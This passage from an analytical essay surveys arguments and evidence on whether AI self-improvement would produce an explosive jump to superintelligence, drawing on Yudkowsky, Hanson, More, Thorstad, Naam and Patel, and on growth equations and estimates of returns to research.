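Hanson called this the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth, but he asked whose thinking was supposed to set the doubling time. If it was everyone's, hardware should have improved as humanity grew, yet for a long time humanity grew greatly while computer hardware didn't improve at all. Population had also tripled since 1930 without a matching change in the doubling time. If only hardware researchers' thinking counted, their growing numbers should have shortened the doubling time over the previous half century. Hanson believed they hadn't, though he asked whether anyone had the figures. He also didn't expect that having twice as many researchers the following year would halve the doubling time.

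Counting researchers is an imperfect test of Yudkowsky's assumption, because a thousand people, unlike one person who thinks a thousand times as fast, have to divide up the problem, explain things to one another and avoid repeating work. Still, if thinking were the only thing limiting progress in chips, so many extra people would probably have made some visible difference.

Yudkowsky replied that he had written the scenario to illustrate positive feedback, not as a technical argument. He agreed that it wasn't plausible as it stood, because nobody could justify an endless series of doublings or assume that AIs would have exactly human abilities. He considered it a minimum case because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought. He argued that once AI can affect the speed of progress, the human record is no longer a guide, and positive feedback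 speeds up progress enormously.

Damien Sullivan, another member of the list, pointed out that the feedback already existed. Engineers used each generation of chips to lay out and simulate the next, and he doubted that they could have designed the latest chips in two years without the earlier ones. He accepted that computers would take over more of the work, but couldn't see why the result would be "explosive, as opposed to exponential". This objection is harder to answer than Hanson's. Exponential growth also involves positive feedback, so the existence of feedback doesn't show that doublings will shorten. They shorten only if φ in the growth equation is greater than 1.

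### Yudkowsky's long approach and short jump

In his comment on Vinge's essay (in Brin and colleagues), Yudkowsky forecast two stages of very different lengths. He called the slower one Horizon. It begins when a mind, such as a person enhanced by neurosurgery, first surpasses ordinary humans in at least one area. Better minds and better technology then improve each other. Progress accelerates, wealth rises unevenly and societies come under severe strain. Yudkowsky thought this stage could last a generation.

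Yudkowsky called the rapid stage Transcend. It begins when someone writes a "seed" AI, a program that can improve its own design. He thought writing one would usually take less than a year once Horizon was far enough along. The AI can then make its next improvement in software, without waiting for new technology, and he thought the entire rise could take a fraction of a second. The seed could start out far less intelligent than a person. If ordinary programmers wrote one early, they could avoid the dangers of a long Horizon.

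This is the clearest early account of a long approach followed by a short jump. In it, the gap between the start of extremely fast progress and superintelligence depends almost entirely on what counts as extremely fast. For the same events, someone who thinks the Singularity starts with Horizon could get a gap of 20 or 30 years, while someone who starts it with the seed AI could get a gap of less than a second.

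In a message to Hanson, *Human AI to superhuman* (Yudkowsky, 1998), Yudkowsky explained why he expected the final stage to be abrupt. Either each gain in intelligence makes the AI efficient enough to produce the next gain, or it doesn't. It doesn't in the series of machines whose improvements shrank from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, so progress there soon almost stops. If each improvement instead allowed another a tenth larger, the fiftieth would be more than 100 times as large as the first. Yudkowsky thought a balance between the two was unlikely. He expected a seed AI to advance in sudden leaps separated by bottlenecks, with slow improvement only when people intervened or added computing power.

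Hanson disagreed, based on his experience with economies and AI programming. He argued that people try the easy, valuable improvements first, so later ones are harder. Growth comes mostly from many small gains, and it happens across a whole economy rather than in one isolated mind. He therefore saw little reason to expect a single AI to find a long run of large, easy improvements in its own design.

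Yudkowsky answered that evolution over long periods does look like stability interrupted by leaps, such as the sudden rise of the Cro-Magnons, the early modern humans of Europe. He saw the history of AI the same way, as a few big successes among many failures. He also thought that Hanson's comparisons had the wrong structure. Evolution improved humans, and humans might one day take control of their genes, but a seed AI would improve the same system that was making the improvements.

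That difference is real, but it leaves very little evidence about how such a system would behave. When Hanson asked where the growth estimates came from, Yudkowsky replied, in effect, that he had designed the system and this was how he thought it would work. Later that month he wrote that he could have a superhuman system running within five years if he had a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project and computing power equal to one brain. The Singularity, he wrote, would follow between one hour and one year later. He never had a project of that size, so the forecast was not tested.

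His account of leaps and bottlenecks also allows for a very long wait. He expected programmers to spend a long period adding computers and adjusting the code before a seed AI made its big breakthrough. Even if he was right about the speed of the jump, his argument doesn't establish when it would happen, and an AI that had already made one leap might be stuck at the next bottleneck for years.

### AI that automates AI research

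People who hold this view today rarely rely on a single program that rewrites its own code. They expect AI companies to hand over their research to AI systems, which would then develop the next systems. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, puts the chance at 60% or more that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement. (Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies trying to build such systems. He calls his view a reluctant one.)

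Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews leading AI researchers, gives a fuller version of this view in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), published on 13 November 2026. He expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. He thinks automated research would then produce so much progress in one year that AI would soon equal or surpass the best human experts in every field. He expects this by 2030 and thinks 2027 is plausible. He calls the result superintelligence, although AI that only equalled the best humans would not meet Bostrom's definition.

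Patel's main evidence is mathematics. He says that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, but in 2025 they could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. About a month before he wrote, an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven million-dollar Millennium Prize problems.

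The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities, and that AI research requires them less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, and they value a proof mainly for the ideas it leads to. AI companies want methods that make training cheaper or models smarter, and they can test whether a method works. A system that tirelessly combined known ideas could therefore be much more useful to AI companies than to mathematicians.

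The AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that people could have invented the transformer, the network design behind today's large models, two years before it appeared in a 2017 paper. Many researchers had already identified attention, its central technique, as a good way to pass information across long sequences. If Douglas is right, there may be other valuable combinations of known techniques that nobody has tried. But the right combination is much easier to pick out in hindsight, and a company that had to test thousands of wrong ones on expensive computers would progress more slowly than this example suggests.

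Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel (2025) focused on continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job as people do. He thought then that an AI with this ability might become a superintelligence quite rapidly even without better algorithms, because its copies could work in every occupation and pool what they learned. But he expected the ability to appear first in a broken early version. Three months of arguing with people about the question and watching AI improve in fields where answers are easy to check changed his view. He also cites evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development, including an estimate by METR, an independent evaluation organisation, that Anthropic's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier.

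Patel still thinks that current AI is worse than people at almost everything. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he remarks that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. But GPT-6 is far better than GPT-3 at basically everything, and he expects automated research to produce that much progress in a single year. GPT-3 came out in 2020 and GPT-6 in 2026, so this is a pace multiplier of about six for AI. At the end of that year, AI would be as broadly capable as people and on its way to surpassing them.

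If a sixfold acceleration in AI alone is enough to start the Singularity, Patel's forecast implies that superintelligence would follow somewhat more than a year later. If medicine, construction and the rest of technology must speed up as well, superintelligence might come first, as it would in Good's view, but the two events would still be close together.

Most of the disagreement is about how AI that is excellent at AI research becomes excellent at everything else. One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that researchers can't improve a score until someone has defined a good one, and that turning vague goals into measures a model can't cheat is most of the work. Patel replied that good general measures already exist. For example, researchers can test how well a model predicts text it has never seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He added that improvements in one area tend to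 spread to others. The transformer's inventors wanted better machine translation, but their design also worked for images.

He also answered Wu on data. He and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared the training data and network designs that developers used from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data contributed more than better designs to the improvement in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Most of the data gains came from better ways to filter data or generate it artificially, which AI researchers can do without expertise in any other field. This is useful evidence about learning from text, but weaker evidence about jobs like running a company or treating patients, where success is hard to score and much of what people know isn't written down.

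Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, similarly points out that METR's findings concern the automation of AI research, not what comes after it. People who expect superintelligence to take longer usually dispute that automating AI research leads so directly to superintelligence. They argue that outside constraints, such as the ability to collect data in other fields, delay it. Tadepalli finds this generally plausible, but says he hasn't thought about it enough to take a firm position.

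In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that a superhuman AI researcher would soon lead to systems that can do all white-collar work, because it could be used to build better AI. But he thinks there is a less than even chance of such a researcher in 2027, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the expected outcome rather than a possibility. If he is right about what follows such a researcher, the gap could be very short whenever the first one arrives. But AI research could run at several times its old speed for years while AI remained poor at video editing, if data from other fields is slow to collect.

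## The view that progress speeds up without ever becoming vertical

Someone can expect superintelligence fairly soon and still doubt that the rest of the world will suddenly speed up. In the most plausible version of this view, superintelligence arrives without a Singularity. AI keeps improving exponentially, or somewhat faster, until it is superintelligent. People put it to work and progress accelerates, but drug trials, construction and chip manufacturing limit the pace.

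Growth could even be faster than exponential without becoming vertical, that is, without reaching infinity at a finite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a neglected class of curves that behave this way. Kurzweil's formula, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising, is an example. But growth on such a curve would eventually pass any threshold for "extremely fast", so sceptics also need reasons to think that growth will stay modest.

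### Max More's Surge

The philosopher Max More gave an early version of this view in his 1998 comment on Vinge's essay (in Brin and colleagues). More was sure that human-level AI would arrive eventually, but he doubted both that superintelligence would follow almost automatically and that it would then transform the world within weeks.

More pointed out that people already have human-level intelligence, and that cognitive scientists had not yet used it to make anything smarter. An AI that thought like a very fast human would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. It would get more work done than one person, but so does a community that divides up a problem. He therefore thought large improvements in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

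A superintelligence would also need money and the cooperation of people and companies, most of them much slower than itself. Unless advanced robots or nanotechnology already existed, physical changes would take time. More compared this with office computers, which businesses used for decades before productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", with progress faster than people were used to but nowhere near vertical.

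This argument works best for a single superintelligence. More himself wrote that the effect would depend on how many there were and how far they outperformed everyone else. Software is easy to copy, so a company that had one superintelligence could soon run as many as its computers allowed. The delays also vary by field. Proving a theorem doesn't require building a factory, but a new drug has to go through trials however clever its inventor is. So a Surge would probably be very uneven, with mathematics and software far ahead of medicine and construction.

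### Why later improvements may be harder

In a 1998 comment on the feedback from self-improvement, Hanson described an engineer that repeatedly redesigns itself to be 1% smarter. Suppose the first redesign takes a month. If the task never gets harder, each redesign takes about 1% less time than the last, and the engineer's intelligence reaches infinity after 101 months. If each redesign is 1% harder than the one before, every redesign takes a month and intelligence doubles about every six years. If each is 2% harder, each redesign takes longer than the last.

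Hanson expected the task to get harder because people make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable ideas early, so extra years of schooling eventually add less. Factory workers get faster with practice, but by smaller and smaller amounts. Average IQ scores rose a lot over the twentieth century, but the rise didn't accelerate. Computers made engineers much more capable for decades, but chips also became harder to design, so Moore's law didn't speed up.

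The last example is the most relevant, since the engineers used chips to design better chips. The IQ example is weaker, because a slightly smarter generation can't redesign its own brains.

Hanson also distinguished a jump in output from faster growth. If computers start to think twice as fast, some kinds of work become cheaper and the economy gets larger, but it won't necessarily grow any faster the year after. While the jump is happening, the two look the same in the data.

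It is hard to know how steeply returns would diminish. A post by Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, compares machine design with chess, where large increases in computing power bring shrinking gains in skill. If the speed of improvement rose only with the logarithm of intelligence, intelligence would grow only slightly faster than linearly. The feedback would be weaker than with any value of φ above zero in the growth equation. The post's author finds it very plausible that machine design has returns like these, but doesn't claim to know. This casts doubt on Good's word "unquestionably", but doesn't show that an explosion won't happen.

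Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* applies similar reasoning to today's AI companies. It predicts that AI models will become central to developing new models, but that waste and repetition will grow as companies add agents and computing power. It borrows the idea of a "complexity brake" from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that the more scientists learn about intelligence, the harder it becomes to learn more.

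### Thorstad's five reasons

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives five reasons to doubt that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, though not all of them are about timing.

Thorstad first argues that the claim of an intelligence explosion is extraordinary and so requires extraordinary evidence. In one of Bostrom's later models, for example, AI doubles in intelligence in 7.5 months, is a thousand times as intelligent within 17.9 months, and becomes infinitely intelligent at 18 months. Thorstad's argument affects how confident anyone should be that an intelligence explosion will happen, but it doesn't help to predict when.

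His next reason is that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. Each round of improvement therefore takes longer unless research effort grows, which it often does. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold, but Moore's law continued because companies put in much more labour and money.

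Bottlenecks cap the pace multiplier. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth takes as long as before, the whole process runs only ten times as fast. Thorstad applies this to algorithms and to the mines, factories and power supplies that better hardware requires. The cap might still be high. A tenfold speedup would fit 20 years of progress into two, which many people would call a Singularity.

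Thorstad also points to physical constraints. The best transistors are only about ten times the diameter of an atom, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Limits like these help determine when rapid growth ends, but they don't show that it would end before superintelligence. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows a good deal of intelligence on very little power.

His last reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains.

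But whether a gain counts as linear depends on the scale. In chess ratings, every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so when a rating rises linearly, the odds rise exponentially. This reason can't help date superintelligence until someone specifies a scale and how far away superintelligence is on it.

Thorstad's conclusion is also compatible with superintelligence arriving soon. He argues against people who expect machines to surpass us by about as much as we surpass mice, but Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires much less. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence. He also allows that diminishing returns may not severely hinder research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. If AI needs only a few more doublings to become superintelligent, and each takes two years, superintelligence could arrive within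 about a decade even if all five of his reasons are sound.

### S-curves

Rapid growth often turns out to be the early part of an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. The usual equation is

$$X'(t) = g\,X(t)\left(1 - \frac{X(t)}{K}\right)$$

where *K* is the ceiling. When *X* is 1% of the ceiling, it grows at 99% of the original exponential rate, so the two curves are almost impossible to tell apart. At half the ceiling the growth rate has halved, but *X* is so much larger that it is adding more per year than it ever will again.

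Thorstad cites Theodore Modis's warning that people who extend an accelerating trend tend to forget that it may flatten. Modis estimated that complexity was about halfway through its growth, which is when change is fastest on an S-curve. If he is right, people living through the fastest change in history should expect it to slow down, whereas Kurzweil expects it to keep speeding up.

Alexander Chislenko similarly suspected that people plot whichever quantity is about to peak. In his 1998 comment, he called projecting a trend without analyzing its mechanism "just a mental exercise". He had once calculated with his son how soon the boy would be as big as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

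Chislenko also doubted that faster hardware alone could keep progress going. If programmers could model only a small insect's intelligence, then a million times more memory and speed would give them "a lot of very fast insects". Further advances would require better design methods, which would have to come from slow humans or automated evolution. He was too pessimistic about hardware, because larger neural networks have gained abilities that small ones lacked, but he was right that people also had to invent new methods.

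An S-curve is a good reason to expect rapid growth to end, but a poor way to predict when, because early data contain almost no information about the ceiling. New methods can also start a new curve when an old one levels off, as Kurzweil expects. Whether superintelligence arrives before progress slows depends more on how high the ceiling is than on whether there is one. If AI could become 1,000 times as capable as it is now (on whatever scale), its capability could double about ten times, and superintelligence might require only a few of those doublings.

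### Naam's case against a runaway loop

In September 2026 the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam tried to test AI's self-improvement loop with data from AI companies. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He still expects AI to improve very rapidly by the standards of nearly any other technology.

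*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a formal condition for a loop to sustain its own acceleration. It uses elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI algorithms, *Ȧ* the speed at which it improves, and *C* the capability of the AI systems that help with the research. Efficiency keeps accelerating without outside help if

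$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A} + \varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first term covers the direct effect of existing algorithms on the search for better ones. The product covers the indirect effect through AI, where better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI speeds up research.

For example, suppose that 1% more efficiency makes AI 0.5% more capable, and 1% more capability speeds up research by 0.6%. The route through AI then contributes 0.3. If the direct effect contributes 0.4, the total is 0.7. AI would be improving itself, but each doubling of efficiency would take about 23% longer than the last unless the company also added people or computers. (These numbers are invented. Economists disagree about the real ones.)

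Naam's first piece of evidence for a weak loop is that OpenAI's models needed human help on much shorter real research tasks than their scores on coding tests had led people to expect. A system that needs such help can save researchers a lot of time, but progress still depends on how fast the researchers work.

In a follow-up essay, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence*, Naam (2026) reports that, per researcher, OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. If that relationship were constant, doubling the tokens would add about 7% more experiments. But the number of experiments is a crude measure of research, because researchers might use AI to choose better experiments or to run larger ones. A shortage of computing power could also hold down the number, however good the AI was.

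Naam also argues that companies need more and more resources just to keep up their current pace. Extra training and thinking time both bring steeply diminishing returns, and he reports Anthropic's view that more powerful AI has been key to maintaining the pace of progress. On this account, AI is already doing valuable research, but the problems are getting harder about as fast as the researchers are getting better. Hanson described the same pattern in chip design, and it would produce steady exponential growth.

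Naam's remaining argument from the data was that AI progress showed no sign of runaway acceleration. Later evidence has affected this part of his case the most.

His October follow-up asks whether companies could make up for a weak loop by running millions or billions of AI researchers. He concludes more agents solve many problems faster, but do much less to help AI solve harder problems. In the experiments he reviews, those gains often shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. He thinks a self-sustaining loop would probably require repeated conceptual breakthroughs, and sees little evidence that adding copies of today's models would produce them.

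Naam calls his estimate of the loop tentative, asks for better data, and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. He also considers only improvements in software. Money, chips and economic growth have their own feedback loops, so a software loop that can't sustain itself could still contribute to rapid progress while investment keeps rising.

The economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's September essay on his blog, says he is agnostic about an intelligence explosion. In his introduction to the essay, he argues that AI will probably soon be strongly superhuman in most or all respects anyway, and that the AI of 2040 will look godlike whether or not there is an explosion in 2027. On this view, superintelligence could arrive without a Singularity.

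### Patel's answers to objections

On 24 November 2026, Patel replied to readers of his own essay, not to Naam, but his replies address some of the same doubts. A reader called Jim asked whether Patel had a real job in which he used AI every day. Jim said that he had one himself and was seeing nothing like the progress Patel described.

Patel largely accepted the complaint. He thinks it is naive to assume GPT-6 can do all office work. He estimated that information technology makes up 1% of the economy, and that the well-scoped coding tasks AI does well make up a small fraction of that. But he thinks AI research resembles those coding tasks more than most jobs do, because researchers can check many of their results. AI could therefore become excellent at research while remaining of little use to Jim.

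Besides the transformer, he gave reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, as an example of an advance that spread beyond its first use. Developers first built and debugged these models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and people now use them in many other fields.

This is a good answer to people who see AI perform clumsily at work and conclude that AI research can't be speeding up. It is a weaker answer to Naam, because his token and experiment figures come from inside an AI company, where the work is the kind Patel expects AI to automate. Patel also argues that AI already works at about ten times human speed and that automated researchers could work around the clock. Naam accepts that AI can make research faster but doubts that this leads to harder discoveries.

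Much of their disagreement therefore depends on what kind of ideas AI research still needs. If a tireless search through combinations of known techniques is enough, as Patel thinks, Naam's evidence about breakthroughs matters much less. But if the easy combinations run out first, an automated laboratory could spend years making small gains.

### Whether AI progress has already accelerated

In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (30 November 2025), El Louadi claimed that nobody had ever observed the intelligence explosion Good described. He wrote that experiments in self-improvement brought modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off, and that human researchers had come up with every major new design since 2023. This was a reasonable challenge to people who spoke as if an intelligence explosion had begun, but his data could not have shown an acceleration even if there had been one.

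One of El Louadi's graphs shows AI progress from 2012 to 2025 as a smooth line with no upward break. He used a standard formula to convert growth in training compute into expected performance and plotted that instead of measured performance, so the graph would not show any extra progress from AI-assisted research.

His other graph compares research spending with yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Spending rose from $52 billion a year in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the gains fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But MMLU scores can't exceed 100%, so gains had to shrink as models approached that limit.

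Later measurements count against both El Louadi's claim and Naam's. METR attributed most of the doubling in Anthropic's pace to AI. Salvaggio (2026) treats METR's report with some suspicion in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* because Anthropic commissioned it and redacted key evidence. Smith (2026) reports in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also found an acceleration, although each unit of progress was costing more and ideas were probably getting harder to find.

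Even so, one doubling of the pace is compatible with the sceptics' view. More expected a Surge, and Hanson's distinction between a jump and faster growth applies here too. If AI assistance makes researchers twice as productive and the effect then levels off, progress will be faster than before without approaching the vertical. It would be harder to reconcile the sceptics' view with a second doubling, followed by a third after a shorter interval.

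### Why the economy has barely moved

The wider economy shows little sign of acceleration so far. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that data centre construction alone had raised US output by about 0.3%. Most of the investment went on imports, which don't add to US output. Construction and the accompanying rise in share prices had together raised output by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

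These figures cover the effects of spending but not AI's effects on productivity. Furman believes that AI has begun to raise productivity slightly, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) also finds only small effects. It reports that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that the recent rise in productivity probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

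None of this contradicts the evidence of faster AI research, because AI research is a small part of the economy. If this research made up 0.2% of national output and AI doubled what it produced, national output would rise by only 0.2%. The larger benefits would come later, after companies had trained new models and other firms had reorganised their work around them, as they had to do with office computers.

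National output is a poor early warning of superintelligence, because an AI company could build a superintelligence while most firms were still working out how to use earlier AI systems. Economic growth that year might look ordinary. If the economy later started to grow extremely fast, superintelligence would have come first, and the gap from rapid growth to superintelligence would be negative.

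## Whether each improvement makes the next one easier

Nearly everyone in this debate agrees that better AI helps people build still better AI. They disagree about whether that help grows faster than the difficulty of making further improvements. If it does, each doubling of AI capability takes less time than the last, and AI could pass from human level to superintelligence during a burst of extremely fast progress. If it doesn't, superintelligence may still arrive, but without a runaway feedback loop to speed it up.

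### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, named this question "returns on cognitive reinvestment". An AI can use its thinking to develop faster computers or better algorithms, which let it think more or better and so make further improvements. The question is how much it gains relative to the thinking it puts in.

He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, though he didn't claim that minds behave like uranium. Each neutron in a reactor can split an atom and release more neutrons, and *k* is the average number that one neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's reactor in Chicago reached a *k* of 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until his team shut it down. Yudkowsky described three possibilities for AI:

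- **Fizzle (*k* below 1).** Suppose an AI gets back only the logarithm of the work it puts in. A thousand units of work then return about 6.9, and reinvesting those 6.9 raises the return by less than 0.01. People could build millions of copies of a mind like von Neumann's and get little more from them than from one.
- **Combustion (*k* slightly above 1).** AI joins an economy of billions of people who already reinvest what they discover. Growth speeds up gradually as AI does more of the work. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson.
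- **Explosion (*k* far above 1).** People never managed to turn the gains from farming, science or computers into larger or faster brains. AI could do the equivalent, so its growth should be much steeper than ours.

Yudkowsky also used human evolution to argue for an intelligence explosion. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains don't seem to require exponentially more effort. He admitted that the argument was greatly oversimplified. It is also about natural selection, which may run out of easy improvements much sooner or much later than engineers do.

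The reactor is a slightly misleading analogy for accelerating progress, because a constant *k* above 1, however large, gives only exponential growth. Yudkowsky also had no way to measure *k* for AI, and believed nobody understood thinking well enough to calculate it the way Fermi had for uranium. Economists have since tried to estimate something similar from the history of research.

### The growth equation for AI research

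Most of these estimates start from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta\,L^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. When economists apply the model to AI, *A* is usually efficiency, meaning how much work an AI system does with a given amount of computing.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers speed up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed. If λ is 0.5, doubling them makes progress only 1.41 times as fast, because some of them repeat the same work. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each time efficiency doubles, the percentage rate at which the same researchers can improve it falls to 71% of what it was.

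With a fixed number of people, any β above zero makes growth slow down. In Jones's original model, growth continues because the population keeps rising. AI offers another source of researchers. If AI does all the research, the amount of labour equals the computing devoted to it, *C*, multiplied by the AI's efficiency, so *L* = *CA*. As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows, putting that into Jones's equation gives

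$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta\,C^{\lambda}A^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta} = k\,A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

where *k* = δ*C*^λ, which is constant if the number of chips is constant. (This *k* has nothing to do with the reactor's.) It is the same equation that Sandberg used for knowledge, with φ equal to 1 + λ − β. Growth therefore accelerates only if λ is greater than β.

Researchers usually express this condition as returns to research, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort. In Jones's model that number is λ/β. To keep efficiency growing at a steady percentage rate, *L*^λ has to rise as fast as *A*^β, so one doubling of labour supports λ/β doublings of efficiency. When AI supplies the labour, every doubling of efficiency also doubles the labour. If returns are above 1, that is more labour than steady growth requires, so the next doubling comes sooner, while if they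 are below 1, it is less and the next doubling takes longer.

Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table starts from a first doubling of 12 months.

| Doublings of efficiency | Total time if λ − β = 0.5 | Total time if λ − β = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 20 months | 29 months |
| 3 | 26 months | 53 months |
| 5 | 34 months | 11 years |
| 10 | 40 months | 75 years |
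| No limit | 41 months | never ends |

In the middle column, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last, so all the doublings, however many there are, fit into about 41 months. In the right-hand column, each takes 1.41 times as long as the last. The difference in total time is only about nine months after two doublings, which a lucky discovery or a delayed product could hide, but it grows to more than 70 years after ten.

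The equation describes the amount of AI labour, not its quality. After ten doublings, a company could run 1,024 times as many AI researchers on the same chips, but none would be smarter, and a crowd of human-level researchers doesn't meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls this a labour explosion. It treats the model as something like a lower bound, because the AI researchers could also work on making AI smarter. That is a fair point about speed, but the equation can't show how much labour getting from a human-level mind to a superintelligent one takes.

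### What happens if returns are below 1

A loop with returns below 1 can still produce a lot of progress before it slows. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, estimates that AI software was doubling in efficiency about every six months. If AI took over all the research, having many more researchers might shorten the doubling time to a month or two.

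If the first doubling of efficiency takes one month and returns are 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Efficiency therefore rises about 30-fold in a little under a year, and much more slowly after that. With returns of 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the formula gives infinite efficiency in less than three months.

Eth and Davidson think a 30-fold gain in one year is perhaps close to the pace at which the best AI systems were already improving, once better chips and higher spending are included. But their example starts with AI that can already do the work of any AI researcher, so a few of these doublings might be enough for superintelligence.

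### Estimates of returns to research

Researchers can estimate returns before research is fully automated. If efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily, returns equal the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Efficiency and effort are both hard to measure, however.

The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues, who in 2020 compared rates of improvement with the amount of research behind them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that industries from farming to semiconductors have needed ever more research to keep growing at a steady rate. This shows that β is above zero. It doesn't show that returns are below 1, though people often cite it as evidence against an intelligence explosion.

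Chips are a good example. The eighteenfold fall in the productivity of chip research between 1971 and 2014 means that research effort had to rise about eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings, to keep Moore's law going. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times in that period. That implies returns of about 5. Ideas about chips became much harder to find, and each doubling of effort still bought several doublings of the product. (A chip industry run by AI would still have to build factories, which the growth equation leaves out.)

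For software, *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) surveyed ways to estimate Jones's equation and warned that practical difficulties can make the results highly uncertain or unreliable. Its estimate for computer chess was 0.83. Eth and Davidson used related work by the research group Epoch AI on image recognition and several other kinds of software. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) compared some of these figures with later estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill and a new one of his own.

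| What researchers measured | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho) | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Image recognition (Epoch AI) | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Image recognition (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Efficiency of AI on fixed tasks (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only one of the ranges excludes values below 1. Epoch AI also estimated 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for how efficiently game-playing AI learns from data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. The spread suggests that returns vary a lot between kinds of software, so the estimates for chess and image recognition are weak evidence about returns for the language models that would do the research.

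Small changes in the inputs can move an estimate across the threshold. Epoch AI estimated that the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a range of five to 14 months. Tadepalli estimates that research staff at the leading companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. Combining these estimates gives returns of 1.9 at the fast end of Epoch AI's range and 0.7 at the slow end.

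Staff numbers are also a doubtful measure of research effort, because AI companies have bought chips even faster than they have hired people. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year. If research effort had grown that fast, Tadepalli's estimate would fall from 1.07 to about 0.8.

Another weakness is that most estimates use the cost of training a model to a given standard, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the cost of running a trained model. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that nobody knows how similar the returns are for training and running. It adds that computing power grew quickly throughout the period the estimates cover, so some of the apparent progress in software may have depended on having more chips.

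### Better AI and cheaper AI

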